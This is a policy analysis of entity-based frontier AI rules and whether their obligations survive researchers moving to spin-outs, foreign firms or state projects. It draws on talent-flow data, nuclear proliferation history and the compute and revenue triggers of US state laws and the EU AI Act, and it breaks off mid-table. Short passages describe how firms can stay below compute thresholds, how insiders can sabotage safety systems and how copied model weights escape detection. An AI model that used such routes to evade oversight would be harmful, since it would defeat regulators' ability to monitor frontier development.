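# Researcher Mobility and Entity-Based AI Rules: Do Obligations Follow People Between Firms and Countries?

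## What are entity-based AI rules, and how could a departing researcher weaken them?

An entity-based AI rule places duties on an organisation because of its features, such as its yearly spending on AI research. Other rules apply to particular AI models or uses. Supporters of the entity-based approach want governments to supervise the handful of companies that build the most advanced systems, through requirements that range from public reporting to a full operating licence. These duties bind the company, but its researchers can resign and may then do similar work for an employer that has no such duties, at home or in another country.

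### Models, uses and organisations

A model-based rule applies to any AI model with certain properties. For example, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models above a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A use-based rule applies to what people do with AI, whoever built it. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required developers, distributors and larger business users to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affect a consumer's access to things like insurance, banking or a job.

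An entity-based rule applies to an organisation because of a characteristic of the organisation itself, such as its research spending or revenue. The test that decides whether the rule applies is called the trigger, and an organisation that meets it is a covered developer. American banking law has long worked like this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banks with $250 billion or more in assets, which face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve because of their size.

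Actual statutes mix the types. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses a compute threshold to identify developers and a revenue threshold to identify the large ones (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI legislation). But the duties fall on the developer. The act mainly gives individual employees rights, barring developers from retaliating against staff who assess catastrophic risks and report a danger to the authorities.

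Licensing is among the strictest entity-based rules. An organisation needs a regulator's permission before it can carry on the regulated activity, and the regulator can set conditions or withdraw permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a regime in which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems. A developer may be unlicensed because it falls below the threshold for needing a licence, is outside the jurisdiction or is breaking the law.

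Entity-based regulation and licensing are distinct, as American proposals show. Ball's (2025) draft statute, in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, has a trigger based on company spending, but it describes tort law as better suited to AI than licensure. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime for models, requiring a developer to get approval before each release of an advanced one, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The FRONTIER Act would license the independent bodies that audit very large developers, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Trahan's office. Current federal practice, like the MONITOR Act, concerns releases. The Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that the administration cleared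 a broad launch in July 2026.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to licensing the organisation itself. It would create a federal department to issue permits to AI labs for work on "advanced" AI, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. Licensing of AI developers in the United States is therefore still mostly at the proposal stage.

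### Why regulate the organisation?

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a technology policy analyst and a Yale law professor, makes the fullest argument for entity-based rules. Part of the argument is that rules based on training compute can become outdated quickly. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that performed better when given more computing power to work through a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute, already a rough proxy for danger, had become less reliable within weeks.

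Later work supports this criticism of compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds do not cover inference, the computing a model does when it answers. It also lists ways to reach leading capabilities while staying below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing components of existing ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the compute needed for pre-training, the first and once the dominant stage of training, as an example of a proxy that went wrong. *Beyond Training* would still keep compute as a first screen.

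Ball and Ramakrishnan think a rule that named dangerous capabilities directly, instead of using a proxy, would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities, since finding one would subject them to the rule. A legislator without technical training can follow the identity and budgets of the leading companies, which also change more slowly than the companies' models do.

The other part of the argument, which matters more here, is that some dangers come from how a developer runs itself, and rules about models would miss them. A developer might guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it, fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body that was meant to prevent both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think advanced AI is more like banking than drugs in this respect. A pill rarely becomes riskier because of something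 its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that companies increasingly keep such methods to themselves for commercial reasons, and that protecting them from theft is likely more neglected than protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights but has no equivalent requirement for algorithmic secrets.

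Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by doing the work. It is hard to write down and moves mainly with the people who have it. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?* reports a description of the top researchers as having built up "tribal knowledge" that is almost impossible to replicate.

Resignations pose a problem for entity-based rules that their defenders have not discussed at length. When an engineer resigns, the model weights stay on the company's servers, but at least some of the methods and judgement leave with the engineer. So the more we accept that the danger lies in an organisation's know-how rather than its models, the more a resignation should worry the regulator.

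### Two familiar objections

Ball and Ramakrishnan answer two objections, and both resemble the problem of departing staff without being the same.

One objection is that a developer could split its research spending among several related companies so that none of them meets the trigger. The reply is that courts and regulators have long dealt with this trick. They can look through a sham company to its owners, pool the assets of related firms in a bankruptcy, or treat businesses under common control as one. Very few companies work at the frontier of AI, so an attempt would also be easy to notice. Ball's draft statute adds together the spending of affiliates under common control, and it counts a stake of 25 percent of the voting interests as control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the FRONTIER Act would add a public registry of large developers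 and require them to disclose who ultimately owns them. The reply seems right, because a regulator can trace common ownership.

The other objection is that entity-based rules miss dangerous developers behind the frontier. If the ability to help design a biological weapon spreads to cheap models, supervising five or ten large companies won't contain it. Ball and Ramakrishnan maintain that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need distinctive rules, but they concede that they have no very good answer for how to regulate everyone else. The California legislature made a similar concession in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be needed.

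Bommasani and colleagues go further. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model, and they advise against generic measures of company size such as head count. A trigger based on AI research spending avoids some of that criticism because it doesn't depend on the size of the rest of the business. It would still miss a newcomer that achieved a lot with little money.

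Staff departures raise a different problem from either objection. When a developer splits itself up, a single owner stands behind the pieces, and the legal remedies work by finding that owner. A spin-out, a new and independently owned firm founded by former employees, has no such owner, and its founders may well be competing with their old employer. The objection about developers behind the frontier concerns capabilities that have already spread widely. A departure moves know-how from the regulated group to one place outside it, and the people who carry it may have frontier knowledge from their first day, while their new firm has spent almost nothing. Enough departures would help to produce the wider spread. But lowering the trigger, the natural response to small dangerous firms at home, does nothing about a researcher who has moved abroad.

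Lawmakers could avoid the gap by binding people as well as companies. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by Sanders and Casar, "no person or entity" may develop superintelligent AI, and individuals who do so face up to 20 years in prison. Unlike a company's duty to hold a licence, this prohibition follows a researcher from one domestic employer to the next.

### Five kinds of move

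The effect of a departure depends mostly on where the researcher goes, because the old employer's obligations hardly change. A covered developer that loses its chief scientist must still maintain its safety framework, publish reports on new models, and report serious incidents and the risks of its own internal use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds these usual duties in both state laws and a federal draft. Any duty to secure its systems also continues. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks insiders among the most significant risks to weights and intellectual property, and cites advice to cut the number of people with access. Restricting access can limit what researchers see before they leave, but it gives the firm no control over what they do next.

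A departing researcher may join **another covered developer**. This move is common at the top of the field. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem". The new employer's own duties cover the researcher's work from the first day, but the level of protection may still change. Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework, so a researcher can move from a developer with a strict framework to one with a looser framework.

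When a researcher leaves to start a firm below the trigger, the old firm keeps all its duties. The new firm has no AI-specific duties until it meets the trigger, although contract, tort and criminal law apply from the start. Counting affiliates together brings in the new firm only if the old employer controls it, for instance through a 25 percent voting stake under Ball's draft. If a firm needs a licence before it trains a certain kind of model, the founders must apply before they begin, but if only past spending triggers the licence requirement, they can begin at once.

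When a researcher moves to an unlicensed firm abroad, the old firm keeps its duties at home. The new employer is subject to the host country's rules, which may be stricter, looser or absent. The home country's AI rules may also apply to the new employer if it sells or operates there, but a firm that does neither can mostly ignore them.

A researcher who leaves for a state project, such as a government laboratory or military programme, may take on heavy obligations, including a security clearance and lifelong secrecy. These obligations protect secrets but don't give an outside regulator any say over the safety of the work. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the project belongs to a foreign government, the home state's licensing authority has no power over it.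 The former employer remains covered for its own work.

A whole team can leave through an **acqui-hire**, in which one firm hires another's key staff, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the company. This is the only case in which the old firm needs watching. It still owes its duties, but the people who carried them out may have gone, and the duties may lapse if its spending then drops below the trigger. If the hiring firm is a covered developer, its duties extend to the team's work immediately. If it isn't, a team that already works together has left the regulated sector in one transaction, and a test of common control would not cover the move because no company changed hands.

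### When does a departure defeat the rule?

Researchers leave for many reasons, including pay, a company's mission and access to computing power, and few of them may be thinking about regulation. Their motives are therefore a poor guide to whether a departure defeats an entity-based rule. It does so only if the risky work continues, without equivalent duties, and at a scale that matters. If any of these conditions is not met, the rule survives, though it may be weaker than before.

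Whether the risky work continues depends on the researcher's new job. A specialist in training methods who leaves a regulated firm to build medical software takes that knowledge out of the firm but, for now, does not use it.

A researcher's new firm may face equivalent duties even without an AI licence, if a foreign regulator, an export-control law or a criminal prohibition controls the same risk in practice. The comparison also depends on the duties at the researcher's old firm, because having to publish a safety plan is not equivalent to having inspectors on site.

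Scale is the hardest to judge. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which three researchers leaving with only what they remember do not have. But an algorithmic secret is valuable because it lets a developer train a powerful model with fewer resources, so the researchers whose departure matters most may also need the fewest resources. The importance of a small group also depends on the rule's purpose. For Ball and Ramakrishnan, the chief task of regulation, at least for now, is to let government and the public understand what is happening at the frontier. Even a small group working out of sight reduces that understanding, long before it could cause a catastrophe. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe can better tolerate such a group, and it may have a second means of control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests making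 access to the newest AI chips conditional on taking part in the regime, which would limit an unlicensed firm whomever it hired.

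## How often do leading AI researchers move, and how much capability goes with them?

About 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, and it uses the figure to consider whether inspectors could keep track of the people in the field. A licensing authority would want the same count, because losing ten researchers out of 5,000 matters less than losing ten out of 150.

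### How many researchers are there?

Scher and colleagues started from the names credited on six well-known models.

| Model | Company | People credited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

Anthropic and xAI do not give enough detail about how many people contribute to their models, and other companies may also have enough talent to matter. The estimate was therefore rounded up from 2,708 to 5,000, so nearly half of it is an allowance for people who could not be counted. The count of 2,708 is also rough. Google credits more than twice as many people as OpenAI, and some of that gap may exist because Google gives credit more generously. The lists also date from different points in 2024 and 2025, so someone who changed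 employers in between could appear twice.

A count from 2026 is four times as high. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Zeki worked from public information, left out managers and executives, and may have missed people. Growth explains only a little of the difference, since research and engineering hiring has risen by about 23 percent a year. Most of the difference probably comes from Zeki's definition, which includes everyone with a relevant job, whether or not they worked on a flagship model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a later paper by one of the treaty's authors, treats tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure.

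Far fewer people could run the whole development of a frontier model. David Luan, as head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in a 2025 interview that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to do it. Scher and colleagues put the critical group in the hundreds. Luan's number is one executive's judgement, so it is weak evidence of the group's size, but it shows how much the answer depends on who leaves. A start-up that hires 20 engineers from a field of 5,000 has taken 0.4 percent of the field. If all 20 were among the people Luan would trust, it would have taken at least 13 percent of that group.

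### How often do they change jobs?

The best retention figures come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that checked how many of the people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic had kept 80 percent, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. If people left at a constant rate, Anthropic was losing about 11 percent of these hires a year and Meta about 20 percent. The figures cover employees in general, and they stop around early 2025, before Meta's expensive recruiting drive that summer.

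Zeki's data allow a rough check. Zeki reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7, and that these workforces have grown by roughly 152 and 97 percent a year since 2022. Dividing each growth rate by the hiring ratio minus one gives yearly exits as a share of the starting workforce, about 7 percent for Anthropic and 21 percent for OpenAI. These estimates are approximate because the growth rates and ratios cover different periods, but they are close to SignalFire's and suggest that between one in fourteen and one in five technical staff leave a leading lab each year.

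Google DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures has changed most sharply. Nolan reports that it hired about 12 people for each departure in the second quarter of 2023 and about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind is therefore still growing. Zeki also found a "net loss" of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, because they made up 19.2 percent of leavers over the past year and only 15.6 percent of joiners. That finding looks doubtful because, with two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost.

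Where researchers go matters more for entity-based rules than how many leave. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Almost any trigger would cover these three companies, which together took 60 percent of the leavers. The other 40 percent includes people who joined other large companies and presumably some who left the industry, so fewer than 40 percent went to small new firms. That share may be rising, though. Tom Hurd, who founded Zeki, describes "a much larger number than usual going to set up their own thing", and taking friends with them.

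Movement between labs is also uneven. OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and at DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1, according to Fortune (2025), which also took its figures from SignalFire. DeepMind's much larger staff explains part of this. The direction matters to a regulator mainly if the labs' safety practices differ, because all of them would be covered developers.

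Moves between countries seem to be much rarer, although there is less data on them. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), traced 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there. That is a loss of about 2 percent a year, compared with the 7 to 21 percent who leave a given lab. The sample predates the rise of China's strongest AI companies, and China now limits foreign travel by some of its own researchers, so the rate in either direction could have changed.

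A researcher can also start working for a foreign company without moving abroad. DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, while France's Mistral AI and America's Anthropic gained the most. In Asia-Pacific, local companies such as ByteDance, Sakana AI and Sarvam AI are gaining share. Counting only people who cross borders would miss many of these job changes.

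### The departures of 2026

In June 2026, two of DeepMind's best-known researchers announced within days of each other that they were leaving. Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic (Kahn 2026, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*). Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper. Of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper, 13 have now left DeepMind.

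Kahn reports that DeepMind's models had lost the top places on leaderboards, but this could be a cause of the departures rather than a result. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly out of frustration over Google's place in the race, along with rivals' cash offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

Others founded firms. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on learning by trial and error, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. Fortune (2026) reports that the firm raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round, at a $5 billion valuation, and had recruited six more people as co-founders by September.

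**Discovery Loop** is larger still. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee since 1999, left in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that the company had raised $1.2 billion, or about $28 million for each of the 43 people on the team, including the founders. Google's parent, Alphabet, was among the investors. Dean writes that the firm already runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations" and that its people are at least ten times as productive as those he has seen elsewhere. As a chief executive who is hiring, he has an incentive to make these claims, and he does not specify the metrics. The funding is less open to doubt because BNN Bloomberg (2026) names the same lead investors, Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures.

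Dean's group raised more than a billion dollars within four months, so the cost of a frontier system is less of a barrier to a small group of departing researchers than it first seemed. Few researchers have Dean's reputation, but those who do are also likely to know the most.

**Mirendil** is a smaller case, but a clearer example of know-how leaving with a person. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, moved from Google to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025. While at Anthropic, Mehta built the first version of the company's internal platform for AI research, at times working alone. Mirendil plans to sell a similar platform to other organisations, such as a university biology lab that wants to build its own model without a machine-learning team. The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026) reports that Mirendil had about 20 researchers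 and engineers and no product when it announced $200 million in funding in June, at a valuation of $1 billion. *Ex-Anthropic Researchers Are Raising Capital For New Startup at $1 Billion Valuation*, an earlier report by Hornstein, Gardizy and Muppidi, said the founders were seeking $175 million. There is no sign that Mehta took any code, but someone who has built a system once can often build it again faster because they remember what went wrong.

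**Core Automation** has a similar aim. Its founder, Jerry Tworek, left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years and wants to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports. The company is working on new learning algorithms and on designs meant to scale better than the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It reportedly raised $100 million at a $1 billion valuation in its first round (Sacra, *Core Automation*). By August it was seeking up to $500 million more and had also recruited from DeepMind and Anthropic, Axios (2026) reports.

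These firms are all interested in automating AI research, as is Recursive Superintelligence, which had eight founders when The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) described it in May. A licensing authority would probably worry about this work more than most, and it is the main business of these companies, which are months old. Whether existing laws cover such firms from the start is a separate legal question.

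Some founders return to the large companies they left. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year, and Axios reported that she was returning to OpenAI. Shazeer had already left Google once, to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, and returned in 2024 when Google licensed Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion. Some researchers spend only a few years outside the largest companies, which limits how far their know-how spreads. They can still do a good deal of unsupervised work in that time.

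### What can a leaver reproduce?

A new method usually begins as a small experiment. Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computing power was used to develop 36 innovations that went into the pre-training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less than the capacity of eight H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, and about half took fewer than roughly 10²¹ operations in total.

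Completing 10²¹ operations takes very little hardware. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would do it in about four days. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so eight would cost about $250,000, and renting them for a short project would cost far less. Scher calls a cluster of this size effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

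So a researcher who leaves with an idea for a better training method can often test a small version almost anywhere. Barnett's result warrants some caution, though. Both models come from companies that publish a lot about their methods, and more closed labs' secrets may have taken more computing power to find. The other half of the innovations needed more computing power, and among the compute-intensive ones the requirement was doubling each year.

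A small test also can't always show whether a method is worth using in a large model. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They ran small experiments with and without the period's main innovations and found that those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain. Adding other innovations from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older kind of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with training compute.

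Suppose an old method needs C operations to reach a certain level of performance, and a new method needs only C^0.9. The new method is then C^0.1 times as efficient, which is about 40 times for C = 10¹⁶ and about 250 times for C = 10²⁴. If the new method also has overhead that makes it 50 times slower at either scale, it would be less efficient than the old method at the smaller scale but five times as efficient at the larger one. A team with only enough chips for the small test would therefore reject the method that works better at large scale.

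The opposite mistake seems to be common. In a 2025 interview that Scher cites, Dean and Shazeer said that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly, so labs need larger runs to find out which ones are promising. Both men were then at Google, which could pay for those runs, but researchers who leave a lab don't take that capacity with them.

But researchers who leave do take what they learned from the runs. A senior researcher may remember that one of twenty promising ideas worked at full scale and that the other nineteen wasted months. The old employer used a great deal of computing power to learn this, and the new one can learn it in a conversation. This knowledge is probably the most valuable thing a departing researcher takes, and they can take it without any documents. It also matters more as labs publish less. Nolan recounts a Financial Times report that DeepMind introduced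 a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers in 2025. Hurd's researchers think the tighter rules may have made the lab less attractive to the people who know its unpublished results.

How long such knowledge stays useful is uncertain. A result from a large run may depend on the old lab's data, chips and code, and a departing researcher won't remember every setting. The old lab also keeps running experiments after the researcher leaves. A well-informed researcher can probably bring a new firm close to where the old lab was when they left, provided the firm can pay for a large training run. After that, the new firm has to validate ideas at scale itself to keep up.

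Not every innovation depends on scale, however. Gundlach and colleagues found little difference between small and large runs for many of the innovations they tested. A newcomer that wants a cheap, capable model rather than the best one can also skip the last round of validation.

### What the spread of nuclear weapons suggests

Nuclear weapons designers also needed more than a design on paper to build a bomb. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) draw on interviews with American designers and a history of how the weapons spread. They argue that designers depend on judgement learned from experienced colleagues and from tests, such as when to trust a computer simulation. If no new generation learned this judgement, they conclude, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted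 them later would have to work much of it out again.

Part of their evidence is that countries with help still took longer to test a bomb than the Los Alamos laboratory had. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet test came in 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war but did not test a bomb until 1952.

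These delays do not show the effect of tacit knowledge alone, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A shortage of material would have delayed even a team that knew everything. This ambiguity is informative for AI because the people who moved, or who passed on the design, saved their new programmes from only some dead ends. They could not bring the reactors or plutonium, which were the slow and expensive part.

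Abdul Qadeer Khan's case is closer to that of a researcher changing employers. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 for a Dutch engineering firm that was helping to develop gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and details of the parts suppliers, probably more than almost any other departing employee has taken. Pakistan's government then gave him a laboratory at Kahuta, a large budget, army engineers to build the plant, and help buying equipment abroad. Even so, the laboratory did not produce weapons-grade uranium until the first half of the 1980s, and a separate state body did much of the work on the bomb itself.

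Khan later sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya. Libya had money and received the designs and many of the components, but it lacked Pakistan's industrial organisation and its engineers, who could keep the machines running together for months without breaking. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it still had no working enrichment plant.

This evidence suggests that a departing AI researcher needs a capable organisation to work in, and that most would achieve little alone. The same holds for the chip engineer Liang Mong-song, who left Taiwan's TSMC and later worked for Samsung and China's SMIC, both of which already had factories. But an AI founder faces fewer obstacles than Khan did. Only a state would pay for Khan's plant, because no private investor would fund a secret bomb programme. An AI founder can raise money openly from venture capitalists and rent a data centre.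 AI experiments also take days or weeks, so a new team can learn from its mistakes much faster than Khan's did.

### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do enough research work that a small team may need fewer people with research know-how. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, without help, compared with 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

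METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A spin-out can use these public models too, whereas OpenAI's figures describe work inside OpenAI, where staff may have systems that outsiders can't buy.

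Research help on this scale is cheap for the new firms. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Discovery Loop could match that for its 43 people for about $26 million a year, roughly 2 percent of its seed round. Dean writes that the firm has already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure. Core Automation expects small teams with capable agents to do what used to take entire organisations.

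A single departing researcher with good judgement can now accomplish more, because agents do much of the coding and monitoring that once required a large staff. Luan's 150 people would matter more than the other thousands, at least for a while. But as agents get better at both choosing and running experiments, a new firm would depend less on hiring anyone from that group, and a regulator would achieve less by stopping a particular researcher from leaving. It is unclear how soon that will happen. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and METR's measure requires a model to succeed only half the time.

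Automation does less to reduce the cost of validation. An agent can propose a hundred new training methods overnight, but someone still has to pay for the large runs that show which of them work. Cheap agents would speed up research if researchers were the scarce resource, but would mostly produce more untested ideas if chips were. Scher notes that the extent of this compute bottleneck is not publicly established and that studies of automated research disagree about it. The larger it is, the more a regulator can learn about a firm's capabilities from its access to chips, and the less from its recent hires.

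Access to the best models is also becoming a means of control. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, but its terms of service forbid customers to use its tools to build competing services. Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that such terms were standard among model providers, according to The Next Web. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that invested in Mirendil, complains on its website that Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with advanced AI research blocked alongside risks such as bioweapons. These restrictions are commercial decisions, and a company could relax them for a favoured partner or apply them most strictly to a rival. A government could still regulate this access, for example by requiring developers to check who is using their strongest models for AI research.

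Such a check would have to account for copying. Scher points out that AI systems are trivially easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially smaller systems that run on consumer hardware. A researcher who leaves a lab takes only partial memories and can work in only one place at a time, whereas anyone who obtained the weights of a model that could do the same research would have all of its skill and could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

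## When does a firm founded by former staff come under the rules?

None of the main frontier AI laws applies to a company because of who founded it. In California, New York and Illinois, a new firm comes under the law when it starts a very large training run, and the heavier duties apply only once it has also had annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's main threshold is a tenth as much computing power, but its rules apply only to firms that put a model on the European market. A well-funded spin-out could therefore work for a year or more with few AI-specific duties.

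### The current triggers

California's SB 53 has two tiers of developer. In the text held by AGORA, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or has begun training one and intends to pass that number. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

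Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model that gives details such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer has to write and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and regularly tell the state about risks from models it uses internally.

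The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The change favours spin-outs, because a young lab can spend $100 million on computing long before it earns $500 million.

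Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that takes effect at the start of 2027, though many of its duties begin in 2028 (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026)). It keeps the two thresholds and adds a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. Under the engrossed bill, the audit duty starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a firm first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

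New York and Illinois also forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest any of the three states comes to requiring a licence, though neither text requires the developer to wait for approval. Both set civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report a safety incident breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses.

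The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The state laws include no equivalent power. Lighter duties, such as a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, begin at roughly 10²³ operations. This year's Digital Omnibus delayed other parts of the act but left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, the National Law Review reports.

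California and Europe also differ in how they treat a firm that builds on someone else's model. Suppose a spin-out starts with an open model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. California counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, so on a natural reading the firm now has a frontier model. In Europe the firm would probably not become the model's provider, because its addition is 22 percent of the original training compute and the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one-third.

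Two American proposals would make spending part of the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the prior calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They describe the figure as illustrative. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, requires both a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million in training spending in the past year.

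### Forty researchers and $1.2 billion

Suppose forty researchers leave a covered developer in January 2027, start a company in California and raise $1.2 billion, about as much as Discovery Loop raised for a team of 43. The company spends $600 million in each of 2027 and 2028.

A modern AI chip running at 40 percent of its rated speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips running for 90 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million, and the firm could still afford it at twice that price. A run of 10²⁵ operations would cost only $14 million.

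In 2027 the firm trains its first model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, for about $42 million, and releases it in the United States and Europe. In 2028 it starts a training run of just over 10²⁶ operations. It has some paying customers by then, but its revenue is far below $500 million.

| Trigger | 2027 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, New York and Illinois, lower tier | No | Yes, once the large run starts |
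| California, New York and Illinois, upper tier | No | No, because 2027 revenue was too low |
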